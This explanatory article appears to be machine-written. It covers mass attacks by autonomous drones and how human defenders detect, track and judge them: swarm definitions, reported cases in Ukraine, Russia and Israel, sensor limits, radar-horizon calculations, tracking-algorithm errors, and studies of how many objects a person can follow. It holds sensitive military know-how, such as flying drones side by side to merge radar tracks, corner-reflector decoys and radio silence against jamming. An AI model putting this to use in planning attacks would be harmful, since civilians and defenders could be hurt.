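# Human defence against mass attack by autonomous machines, and why rival militaries build such machines

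## What a mass autonomous attack is and how close present attacks come to it

In a mass autonomous attack, many weapons reach a defender within a short time, steering themselves there with little or no help from human pilots. The weapons are mostly drones (uncrewed aircraft), but missiles, glide bombs and uncrewed boats can be used in the same way. Such attacks became a practical concern after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, as both armies came to depend on cheap drones and then began to automate them.

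Defenders struggle to keep pace because people watch the screens, identify the objects on them and give permission to fire, and each person can do only so much of this in a minute. The number of machines an attacker can launch depends on money and factories. A Shahed-136, the Iranian drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to make, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million. This raises the questions of whether people can still track, judge and stop the machines when hundreds arrive together, and what happens between rival militaries once each hands the job to its own machines.

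### Numbers, autonomy and coordination

Journalists and officials call almost any large group of drones a "swarm", which causes much of the confusion about how far the technology has come. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A mass attack sends many weapons against a defender in a short time, whether or not they coordinate. A swarm is a group of machines that exchange information and adjust their joint behaviour without a human directing each one. An attack can involve autonomy, mass or swarming without the other two.

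Iran's raid on Israel in June 2025 was large but involved little autonomy. Iran launched more than 100 drones, including Shahed-136s, towards Israel, a flight of 1,700 kilometres. The Shahed is a one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target. Its crew load the route as a list of coordinates before launch, and the usual version can neither report back nor take a new route in flight. It steers itself to a point that a person has already chosen. When the defenders shot down some of the drones, the others could not change course in response.

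In 2021 trials of the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, four small bombs released together communicated to decide which of them would hit which target. They were coordinated, but four weapons are too few for a mass attack. A lone drone that searched a field and attacked whatever it recognised as a tank would be an autonomous weapon, but its attack would be neither massed nor coordinated.

Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), explains that drones can arrive from several sides in the same minute by following a synchronised plan, without exchanging messages in flight. From the ground, it is easy to mistake this for drones coordinating with each other as they fly, but the group cannot revise the plan when something goes wrong.

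A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Weapons have been able to navigate on their own for decades. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images of the ground against stored ones in the 1980s. The ability to choose a target is new, but weapons with either ability are often called autonomous. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the US drone-software company Auterion, counts 6,000 "autonomous strikes" in Ukraine by drones that carry its technology, yet he also says that a human commander always checks the target before a drone may strike. Both statements appear in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian rendering of a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. If Meier is right about the checking, these drones are not autonomous weapons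 in the sense defined above.

Machines can coordinate without one of them commanding the rest. In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds described how a simulated flock can form without a leader when each "boid" (bird-like object) follows three rules: stay close to the others, do not bump into them, and fly at about their speed. Each boid reacts only to what is around it. Most experimental drone swarms still start from this scheme.

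But flocking alone does not divide up targets. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in autumn 2025 that the members of a swarm must also share data on their own condition, their flight to the target and any change on the ground. With such data, a group could do things that a salvo on fixed routes cannot. For example, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same outlet that a swarm that meets air defences could send some members ahead to draw fire and the rest through the gap this opens.

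### The kill chain and the place of the person

To stop an attacking drone, a defender has to complete the steps that soldiers call the kill chain: detecting the target, locating it, tracking it, identifying it, engaging it and assessing the result. Suppose a single Shahed is flying at night towards a power station. The defender detects it when a radar, a microphone, a camera or a villager picks up something in the air. The Shahed's 50-horsepower engine makes this easier because it is about as loud as a moped at full throttle. The defender then locates the drone by determining its distance, direction and height. The defence system combines successive measurements into a track, a running estimate of the drone's position and motion, from which a crew can predict where it will be a minute later.

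Defenders must identify the object, which might be a bird, a friendly aircraft, or a Gerbera, one of the decoys that Russia mixes into its raids to make defenders waste time and ammunition. To engage a target, they assign a gun, a missile or an interceptor drone to it and fire. The crew then check whether the Shahed has fallen and, if it has not, try again for as long as time allows.

A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or three kilometres a minute. If a radar picks it up 30 kilometres out, the crew have ten minutes for all six steps and any second attempt, which is plenty of time for one drone. If forty drones arrive together, the crew still have only ten minutes, or fifteen seconds for each drone if they deal with them one after another.

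Most of the argument about autonomy concerns the decision to engage, and three phrases describe a person's role in that decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. For example, an officer looks at the track, agrees that it is a Shahed and gives permission to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the engagement or can stop it, perhaps because the weapon has no radio link. Attackers face the same choice about their own drones. An autonomous weapon, as defined above, has its human on the loop or out of it.

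People use these labels loosely. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that people occupy a middle position in the trials of Swarm Forge, an American competition for swarm software: drones may find and attack a target autonomously, but a commander confirms the choice. A commander who has to confirm is a human in the loop, whatever the official name. The confirmation helped in a June 2026 trial in which the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed to attack white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and the commanders turned the proposals down. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

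### Piloted drones and small groups

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, from wooden sheds on lorries parked near Russian air bases. Ukrainian agents had hired the lorry drivers, who did not know what they were carrying. The shed roofs lifted to release the drones, each with a payload of a little over three kilograms. Ukrainian pilots steered them remotely towards long-range bombers. If the signal lagged, failed or was jammed, an onboard system took over. Its developers had trained it on images of the bombers, including the best points to hit, and when the live picture matched, the drone flew at the target at full power. Ukraine's security service claims hits on 41 aircraft. Scientific American reports that conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

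The raid relied mainly on pilots, with the recognition system as a backup that let a drone finish the attack alone if it lost its pilot. Scientific American treats this system as what made the raid more than a mass launch. That is partly right because the drones could act alone, but no account of the raid describes them exchanging information. Veselov attributes the success to eighteen months of preparation: the choice of targets, the smuggling, the deception and the timing.

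Ukraine's work on coordination has involved much smaller numbers of drones. The Cipher Brief relayed a Wall Street Journal report that battlefield units had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. By August 2026 Militarnyi was describing groups of up to twenty-five. It reported that with Swarmer's Styx system, an operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and attack between them, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate command for every decision.

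Fink and Westlake (2026) give a far larger figure in *NATO Drones*. They state that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is a company's own figure, since they help to develop the software. It counts missions that the software "supported" without separating single drones from groups, so it cannot be read as 100,000 swarm attacks. In the command centre they describe, the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage.

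The group control spreading at the front in late 2026 is more modest than any of this. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published in November, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. One battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, saved labour this way and doubled its deliveries within a month. But the operator still has to fly each drone by hand for the final minutes, the hardest part of the flight, switching from one drone to the next and giving each their whole attention.

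Auterion has coordinated several drones at once in demonstrations, but in Ukraine drones with its technology strike individually. Auterion (2025) announced that near the end of 2025 it had linked eight short-range drones and two fixed-wing drones from different manufacturers at a demonstration for government customers in Munich, with human operators guiding them. In January, Auterion (2026) announced a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator had commanded three armed drones against three targets at once. Bloomberg reported that the targets were inflatable tanks.

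A Bloomberg reporter watched a later demonstration on a Maryland farm, in which five quadcopters took off and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator selected five patches of pixels on the tank, using a hand-held screen that showed the view from the lead drone's camera, and pressed one button. The drones then flew without further human control. Each tracked its own patch, and would have followed it had the tank moved. They crossed 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk charges instead of explosives.

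So one command launched five attacks, and a defender would have had to deal with five drones at nearly the same moment. But the operator had made every choice, down to the part of the tank each drone should hit. The company has also controlled two groups of eleven drones at once, and Meier says the technology could already run the whole process without a person.

### Machines that picked their own targets

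On two reported occasions, the attacker left the final choice to the machine and people died. The earlier one became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, in what the developers called Terminator mode. The drones used onboard software to search for targets and attacked what they found. Nobody could watch or intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

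The evidence for this is one man's account. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will, since Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. There was also no video, because the drones had no link to send it over. The claim that these drones killed these soldiers is therefore an inference from what lay on the ground later, on a heavily contested stretch of front where other weapons were also killing people.

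Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drone maker wants Ukraine's rule changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. But the account, though unconfirmed, is plausible. Nothing in it is technically far-fetched, and a supplier to the Ukrainian forces gains little by admitting to a breach of Ukrainian policy at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

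Two later accounts, both traceable to the same interview, leave out the doubt. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the test the first confirmed case of its kind. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as established and expresses uncertainty only about whether they were the first.

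The other occasion, which left wreckage to examine, was on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was one of a group of about six Molniya drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack. They think a person programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks out the object to hit, such as a propane tank. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones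 Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that this drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks.

This is much better evidence than an interview, though Ukrainians handled all of it. The reporters saw and photographed the minicomputers in two other wrecks from the attack, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But a person had chosen the petrol station, and the drone acted autonomously only in the last stretch of its flight. It had much less freedom than a machine permitted to attack anything in an area.

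### Whether anyone has yet built a true swarm

Sorted by number, choice of target and coordination, the cases look like this:

| Attack or trial | Machines | Who chose the target | Exchange between the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian raid on Israel, June 2025 | More than 100 | People, before launch | None in the usual Shahed |
| Spider's Web, June 2025 | 117 | Pilots, with image recognition in reserve | None reported |
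| Swarmer groups in Ukraine, from 2024 | 3 to 25 | An operator confirms | Yes: roles, routes, losses |
| Auterion in Maryland, 2026 | 5 | The operator, down to the aim point | Formation flight behind a lead drone |
| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | 10 | The machines, by the developer's account | None reported |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 | People chose the site, the machine the object | No radio signals |

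No case combines large numbers with machines that both choose targets and coordinate. The technology's immaturity is one reason, and vulnerability to jamming may be another. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio link for a defender to jam, so they also could not send each other messages by radio. A swarm needs links between its members, and a defender can try to jam those links. Drones could in principle keep formation like boids, by watching each other through cameras, but they would need more than that to agree on which drone attacks which target.

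The dispute over whether swarms exist concerns the last column. In August 2025 Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, reported that after interviews with at least a hundred specialists they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". In September 2026 an article by Fink and Westlake appeared under the line that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. Swarmer dates its software's combat use from April 2024. The software has no doubt improved since then, but systems of the kind that Fink and Westlake call swarms were already in the field when Bates and Quick reported no evidence of any.

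Bates and Quick differ from Fink and Westlake mostly in how they define a swarm. Bates and Quick imagine two sides with 500 drones each. The Blue drones fly in perfect formation under one operator, and each picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones share an updated picture of the battle over short-range links, assign one drone to each target, and carry on when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red is a swarm by their definition, which also excludes drone light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones controlled by one person. Fink and Westlake require only that one operator supervise several machines that can navigate, exchange information and divide tasks when satellite navigation or communications fail. The definition used here requires machines to exchange information and adjust their actions together, but allows a central controller. Styx therefore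 counts as a small swarm if Militarnyi describes it correctly.

People on both sides have a commercial interest. Bates heads Cachai, a start-up that licenses the kind of distributed software the article says is missing. Fink and Westlake develop the product they say is in successful use. In August 2026, Veselov judged that Styx shows elements of real swarm behaviour but that neither Russia nor Ukraine has crossed the threshold at scale. This judgement fits the cases in the table better than either of the bolder claims.

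Whatever definition is used, a trial could test whether the remaining drones share out the work again after defenders shoot down the lead drone, jam the link to the ground and move the target. Bendett raised much the same question in autumn 2025. Dozens of Chinese drones flew through a bamboo forest in 2022, but nobody was shooting at them or jamming them.

A drone group that depends on one operator or one lead drone has a weak point a defender can attack, whereas a group that can reorganise itself keeps working until it has lost most of its members. Large numbers cause trouble even without that ability. The drones in Russia's Shahed raids generally follow routes set before launch, but they come hundreds at a time and give Ukrainian crews so many tracks to handle that they strain both detection and interceptors.

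## Detecting and tracking many small machines

Before a drone can appear on an operator's screen, a sensor has to pick up energy coming from it, and a computer has to work out that the energy came from one moving object and where that object is going. Air defence systems did both jobs long before drones became a concern. But small drones are harder to detect because they reflect and emit little energy and fly low, where hills and treetops hide them. In a mass attack, they are also harder to track because they look much alike.

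### What each sensor measures

Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, call detection the step of the kill chain that is often the hardest. No sensor detects every drone, and each type fails for different reasons:

| Sensor | What it measures | Reach against drones | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, from echoes | Often 10 km or more, less for small drones | The horizon, clutter, small or slow targets |
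| Radio-frequency receiver | Direction of the drone's own transmissions | Depends on the drone's transmitter | A drone that transmits nothing |
| Microphones | Engine and rotor noise | About 3 km for a Shahed, under 500 m for some small drones | Wind, traffic and other noise |
| Optical camera | Shape and direction | Short, with a clear line of sight | Darkness, fog, rain, cloud |
| Infrared camera | Heat and direction | Short, with a clear line of sight | Fog, rain, cloud, cool electric motors |

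A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and a small change in frequency, the Doppler shift, gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Radar works at night and in most weather and can follow many objects at once, but the enemy can locate it from its pulses.

Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross section, an area in square metres. *Radar and electronic warfare* (Wolff, 2023) lists 5 square metres for an F-16 fighter, 0.032 for a commercial quadcopter and up to 0.02 for an eagle. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so a radar's range grows only with the fourth root of the cross section. The F-16's cross section is about 156 times the quadcopter's, and the fourth root of 156 is about 3.5, so a radar that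 can detect the fighter at 100 kilometres can detect the quadcopter at about 28.

Trees, waves and buildings return echoes too, which radar engineers call clutter. Radars usually remove clutter by discarding whatever moves slowly. According to *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), this filter may fail with drones, which often move slowly. If the crew lower the filter's minimum speed to detect drones, they also detect more birds, some of which have echoes nearly as strong as a quadcopter's.

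A radio-frequency receiver avoids the problem of weak echoes by picking up what the drone transmits, such as video for its pilot. Several receivers can locate both the drone and the pilot. Most Ukrainian and Russian soldiers carry a simple version. But as Pettyjohn and Campbell note, these receivers do not work against preprogrammed or autonomous drones such as the Shahed. The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing either. Drones that need no pilot are therefore harder to find, as well as harder to jam.

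A drone's propellers make noise whoever is flying it, and Ukraine's national warning network, Sky Fortress, detects that noise with about 14,000 sensors on radio towers and telephone poles. Kaszeta (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, explains that each sensor holds a microphone in a small parabolic mirror, like the larger sound mirrors that armies used before radar, and that software trained on drone sounds searches the recordings. Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) reports that a sensor costs $400 to $1,000. The network combines the sound data with radar data and sends the result to mobile fire teams' tablets.

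Microphones have a short range, though. In *“听”见无人机* ("Hearing" drones), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, Zhang Xin (2026) gives a range of three kilometres against a Shahed for FENEK, another Ukrainian system. The range he gives for Sky Fortress against some small drones is only 150 to 450 metres. At 450 metres a sensor covers 0.64 square kilometres, so all 14,000 would cover about 1.5 per cent of Ukraine. The network is therefore useful mainly against loud drones that fly a long way and pass many sensors. Sound also takes nearly nine seconds to travel three kilometres, and a Shahed flies another 440 metres in that time. Other noises can be mistaken for drones, and *DroneShield-AI* (2026) cites false-alarm rates of 8 to 15 per cent for acoustic detection in realistic surroundings.

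Zhang cites a NATO assessment that the Ukrainians tracked all 84 incoming drones by sound in one engagement, and that mobile teams shot down 80 of them. The same article also cites Ukrainian official media, which reported that acoustic networks helped to track about 20 per cent of the targets that entered Ukrainian airspace in 2025. The second figure is the better guide to what microphones contribute because it covers a full year.

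Cameras can show what kind of drone is coming if it is close enough. *EventRadar* (2026) describes how pictures lose the outline of the body and the separate rotor blades at long range. Zooming in helps but narrows the view. Suppose a camera with 1,920 pixels across zooms in until its picture spans one degree. At five kilometres, the picture covers a width of 87 metres, and a quadcopter 35 centimetres across is about eight pixels wide. The camera would need 360 such pictures to cover the whole horizon once.

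So a camera has to be pointed towards the drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that a microphone or radio receiver raise the alarm and direct a camera or radar to the right part of the sky. One type of sensor can also work where another does poorly. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) describes a field test with a single drone in which radio receivers located the drone in 206 of 216 attempts and did best on the part of the flight where the radar did worst. That drone was transmitting, and the receivers would not have helped against one that sent no radio signals.

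### How much warning a radar can give

The curve of the Earth sets an upper limit on the time available. From a height *h*, the distance to the horizon of a sphere with radius *R* is approximately √(2*Rh*). Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 kilometres, a third more than the real one. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the expression becomes √(17*h*), or 4.12√*h*. The radar and the drone each have a horizon, and a straight path between them opens when the two horizons meet:

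distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height in m + √drone height in m)

For a radar antenna 10 metres above the ground, a drone flying at 50 metres crosses the horizon about 42 kilometres away. If it flies straight at the radar at 150 km/h, it arrives about 17 minutes later. At 500 km/h, a speed for a jet-powered drone, it arrives in 5 minutes. A drone flying at 10 metres crosses the horizon 26 kilometres away and arrives in about 10 minutes at the slower speed or 3 minutes at the faster one.

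These figures assume flat ground and a radar strong enough to detect the drone as soon as it rises above the horizon. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, which reproduces an engineering handbook, notes that terrain can hide an aircraft from radar and that reflections from objects on the ground can interfere. The drone's weak echo matters at least as much. A radar that detects an F-16 at 100 kilometres would detect a drone with a quadcopter's echo at 28 kilometres, well inside the horizon. At 150 km/h, that leaves 11 minutes of warning instead of 17. A less powerful radar that detects the fighter at 40 kilometres would leave less than 5 minutes.

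Defenders can gain time by raising the radar. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same low-flying drone is about 255 kilometres away. But height doesn't strengthen the drone's echo, and a radar pointed down also picks up reflections from the ground behind the drone. Defenders can also put sensors far out along the likely routes. A single microphone that picks up a Shahed three kilometres away gives a power station beside it about 50 seconds' warning, after allowing for the time the sound takes to arrive. The same microphone 100 kilometres nearer the border gives more than half an hour, as long as other sensors pick up the drone further along.

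### From detections to tracks

Each sweep of a radar produces a list of positions but does not show which object caused each one. A detection may come from an object that the computer already tracks, from a new object, or from clutter, and a real object may produce no detection at all (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023, *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*). Such misses are common. Wolff puts a radar's usual probability of detection between 0.8 and 0.9, since a more sensitive setting brings more false alarms. At 0.9, a radar facing 100 drones misses about ten of them on every sweep, and a different ten each time.

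Tracking software turns these lists into tracks by repeating a short cycle, which starts by predicting where each target will be. If the radar sweeps the sky every four seconds, a Shahed at 180 km/h flies 200 metres between sweeps, so the software moves the track 200 metres along its last known course. It then draws a boundary, called a gate, around the predicted point. The gate must be wide enough to allow for measurement errors and for a turn by the drone, because the software does not assign detections outside it to this track.

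The software then matches detections to tracks. If exactly one detection lies inside a track's gate, and it lies inside no other track's gate, the software assigns it to that track and shifts the drone's estimated position from the predicted position towards the measured one. The more accurate the radar is compared with the prediction, the larger the shift. If no detection lies inside the gate, the software continues the track on prediction alone and widens the gate over the next few sweeps, because the drone could have turned.

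The software also needs rules for starting and dropping tracks. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) describes a simple rule that confirms a track after a set number of matches in a row and deletes it after a set number of misses in a row. If the rule requires three matches and the detection probability is 0.9, the chance of three in a row is 0.73, so about 27 of 100 drones that appear together will still lack a confirmed track after three sweeps. Requiring only two matches would confirm more drones sooner, but it would also turn more chance pairs of clutter echoes into false tracks. Similarly, allowing more misses before deletion preserves the track of a drone that vanishes behind a hill, but it also keeps tracks on the screen for drones that have already crashed.

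### Why crowding is worse than numbers

Detections of a hundred drones spaced several kilometres apart are easy to match to tracks, because each gate contains at most one detection. Matching becomes harder when gates overlap. Two tracks and two detections can be paired in two ways, seven of each in 5,040 ways, and twenty of each in more than two billion billion. Because any drone may have gone undetected and any detection may be clutter, the real number of possibilities is higher, reaching 130,922 for seven of each. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021) states that adding up every possibility becomes infeasible with more than seven targets, so practical software must use shortcuts, which cause errors of their own.

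Joint probabilistic data association is a short cut that avoids choosing one detection for each track. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the software updates each track with an average of all the detections in its gate, weighted by the probability that each belongs to that track. When two drones fly side by side, both tracks receive nearly the same average. Kropfreiter and colleagues describe how the tracks then drift together until nobody can tell them apart.

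The alternative, multiple hypothesis tracking, compares whole histories of matches over several sweeps and selects the most probable one. It has the opposite fault and places neighbouring tracks further apart than the drones are. When two drones cross, their tracks tend to "bounce". The screen shows the drones approaching and then turning away from each other, although each flew straight on, and from then on each track follows the wrong drone. Kropfreiter and colleagues found in four simulated scenarios that a newer method, belief propagation, merged tracks much less and did not push them apart.

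Better matching cannot help when the radar fails to separate two drones. A radar beam one degree wide is about 350 metres across at a distance of 20 kilometres. Two drones side by side in that beam, at the same distance from the radar, return one echo, so the software receives one detection. Wolff notes that sophisticated radars can still distinguish targets within a beam if their Doppler shifts differ, but drones in formation fly at the same speed. Radar can separate targets much more finely by distance. With a signal bandwidth of 10 megahertz, it can distinguish drones 15 metres apart if one flies behind the other, so an attacker who knows this would send them side by side.

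Researchers have tested the tracking of tightly crowded targets less than the tracking of large numbers of targets. *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) describes simulations in which up to 20 targets came together at practically the same position and speed. It notes that earlier tests with more targets had mostly spread them evenly, so they rarely came close to each other.

### Decoys

Tracking software can follow a decoy such as the Gerbera correctly because it is a real object on a real course. But the track does not show whether the object carries a warhead. The defender has to determine this in the identification step, with less time left and often with a different sensor.

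An attacker can easily make a small drone look much larger on radar by fitting it with a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar wave straight back where it came from. Wolff's guide gives the reflector's radar cross section as 4π*a*⁴/(3λ²), where *a* is the length of an edge and λ the wavelength. With edges of 10 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, this comes to 0.47 square metres, close to the 0.5 that Wolff lists for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The reflector has this effect only over an angle of about 40 degrees, but the attacker knows roughly which way the drone will be facing.

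A drone's speed, height, course and engine sound are harder to fake cheaply. Pettyjohn and Campbell observe that a convincing dummy tank or howitzer needs the right heat, radar and radio signatures, which makes it more expensive and therefore scarcer. The same should hold for drones. A decoy with a Shahed's engine and speed would cost a good part of what a Shahed costs, so the attacker would have little reason to leave out the explosives.

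A camera could identify many of the tracks if there were time to look closely at each one. If one camera needs five seconds to turn to a track, focus and take a usable picture, a hundred tracks would take more than eight minutes. That is about half the 17 minutes of warning that the horizon allows for a slow drone, and the last drones would be much closer by the time the camera reached them. Software that compares the picture with stored images can shorten each look, but the camera still cannot see through cloud.

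### What reaches the operator

Computing power no longer limits the number of objects that can be tracked. In simulation, Beard, Vo and Vo (2018), in *A Solution for Large-scale Multi-object Tracking*, followed more than a million objects at once on off-the-shelf computers, while earlier trackers had managed from fifty to somewhat over a thousand. In one standard method, the work grows with the cube of the number of objects and detections, so doubling both multiplies the work by eight. Beard and colleagues reduced this work by splitting the objects into small groups that hardly affect each other and processing the groups in parallel. The method saves least in a tight formation, where many detections could belong to many tracks, but a few hundred drones are still a small load compared with a million objects.

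Radar manufacturers advertise how many tracks their systems can hold. A seller's figure may be untrue, and even a true one describes the computer's capacity. A buyer can learn little from it about how the radar would perform in a raid unless the maker also states how close together the targets flew, how much clutter there was and how many tracks were wrong.

Software can therefore predict, match, start and drop tracks for a whole mass attack unaided, and the operator gets the finished tracks, mistakes included. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a swap between the tracks of two Shaheds that both have to be shot down anyway. But if the crew have marked one drone as a decoy and another as armed, a swap puts the labels on the wrong drones, and the crew fire at the decoy and let the armed drone pass. A swap between a Shahed and a friendly interceptor is worse, because the crew may shoot down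 their own interceptor and let the Shahed through.

When tracks merge, the crew may count two drones as one, assign one shot and learn of the second drone only when it flies out of the explosion. False tracks waste ammunition or take up the limited attention of someone who has to rule them out. Some systems display a confidence level for each track, which helps with faint or flickering tracks. It helps much less when two tracks have swapped drones, because once the drones separate, each track again has a single clear detection in its gate on every sweep, so the displayed confidence is likely to be high.

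## How many machines one person can watch and decide about

Software can track every drone in a mass attack, but a human operator cannot give each one the same attention. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured one part of this limit by asking people to follow a few moving objects among others that look the same.

### Following objects by eye

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical plus signs on a screen. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. When a solid white square briefly replaced one of the signs, the students had to press a key only if that sign was a target. The targets now looked like the other signs, so the students could identify them only by having followed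 them from the start. With five targets, the students responded to 85.6 per cent of the white squares that replaced targets. The best student missed 6 per cent and the worst missed 28 per cent.

A person might track several objects by moving attention quickly from one to the next. Pylyshyn and Storm tested this idea with eleven graduate students, who tracked four of eight objects. The objects moved fast enough, and close enough together, that anyone who checked them in turn would often return to the wrong one. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated from the objects' paths that checking in turn would give at most about 40 per cent correct answers. The students correctly identified 87 per cent of the flashes on targets, so they had probably followed several objects at once.

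Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that the number of moving objects a person can follow depends on their speed. Their observers watched 16 circles and adjusted the speed until they could only just follow a given number of targets, from one to eight. Going from one target to two lowered the top speed by 30 per cent, and every further target lowered it again. The observers could follow up to eight slow circles, but only one at the highest speeds. Many psychologists had come to think that people have a fixed capacity of about four objects, but these results fit better with a limited supply of attention that people divide among the targets.

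How many objects a person can watch at once also depends on their spacing. Alvarez and Franconeri cite earlier work in which people could pick out only two or three locations at once when the items were close together, but six or seven when they were far apart. Yet crowding does not fully explain why speed makes tracking harder. *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* describes experiments with widely separated objects, in which people could still follow one target at a much higher speed than two.

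Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, asked 17 people to track four of eight discs for four seconds. They found all four in 97 per cent of trials at the lowest speed, 90 per cent at the middle speed and 82 per cent at the highest. In a second experiment, performance also fell when more discs surrounded the same number of targets. Brain recordings from the correct trials showed that attention to the targets was no weaker at high speed. The same laboratory had earlier found that attention to each target weakens as the number of targets rises.

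Speed is hardly a problem for someone tracking drones on an air defence map. If a screen 50 centimetres wide shows 100 kilometres of country, a Shahed flying at 180 km/h moves 1.5 centimetres a minute. The slowest discs in the experiment by Adamian and colleagues moved about 160 times as fast. Crowding is a more serious problem, because two drones 350 metres apart are less than two millimetres apart on that screen. The operator can zoom in to separate them, but then sees less of the sky.

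The map can also show a number beside each track, so the operator does not have to remember which drone is which. Four is therefore closer to the number of drones that one person can follow well enough to notice, without an alarm, when one does something unexpected. It is not the number of drones a crew can defend against.

### When the number of drones changes

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this kind of noticing with simulated drones. They recruited 34 members of the public online in Britain and the United States, 16 for one study and 18 for another, and trained them with a five-minute video and a short practice. Participants watched seven-second clips in which red, blue, green and yellow drones flocked across a map, following the boid rules. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end of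 the clip, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their own mental workload from 1 to 7. Someone who guessed the colour would be right about a quarter of the time.

Hunt and colleagues tested whether the number of drones in the previous clip mattered. In the first study, the flocks had between 4 and 20 drones, and each clip had the same number as the one before, two more or two fewer. The direction of the change made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. In general, a flock felt as easy or easier after a slightly smaller one, and as hard or harder after a slightly larger one. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a small increase eases people into watching more drones, while some of the strain of a larger flock lingers after the number falls.

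The second study used flocks of 8 to 24 drones and changed their size by 4, 8, 12 or 16. Changes of four had much the same effect on workload as changes of two. Changes of eight had little effect on workload but affected accuracy. People who went from 8 drones to 16, for example, did worse than people who had watched 16 twice in a row, and people whose flock shrank by eight did better. Changes of twelve seemed to affect accuracy in the same way. Only one pair of flock sizes was 16 apart, and Hunt and colleagues do not show its results.

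Hunt and colleagues explain the vanishing workload effect as a mental reset, in which a large change shocks people into starting afresh. Several participants described panic or stress when the number jumped. But the researchers had hypothesised that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, and they count this as supported even though the ratings moved closer to that level. The reset idea is reasonable, though it came out of the data and still needs a separate test.

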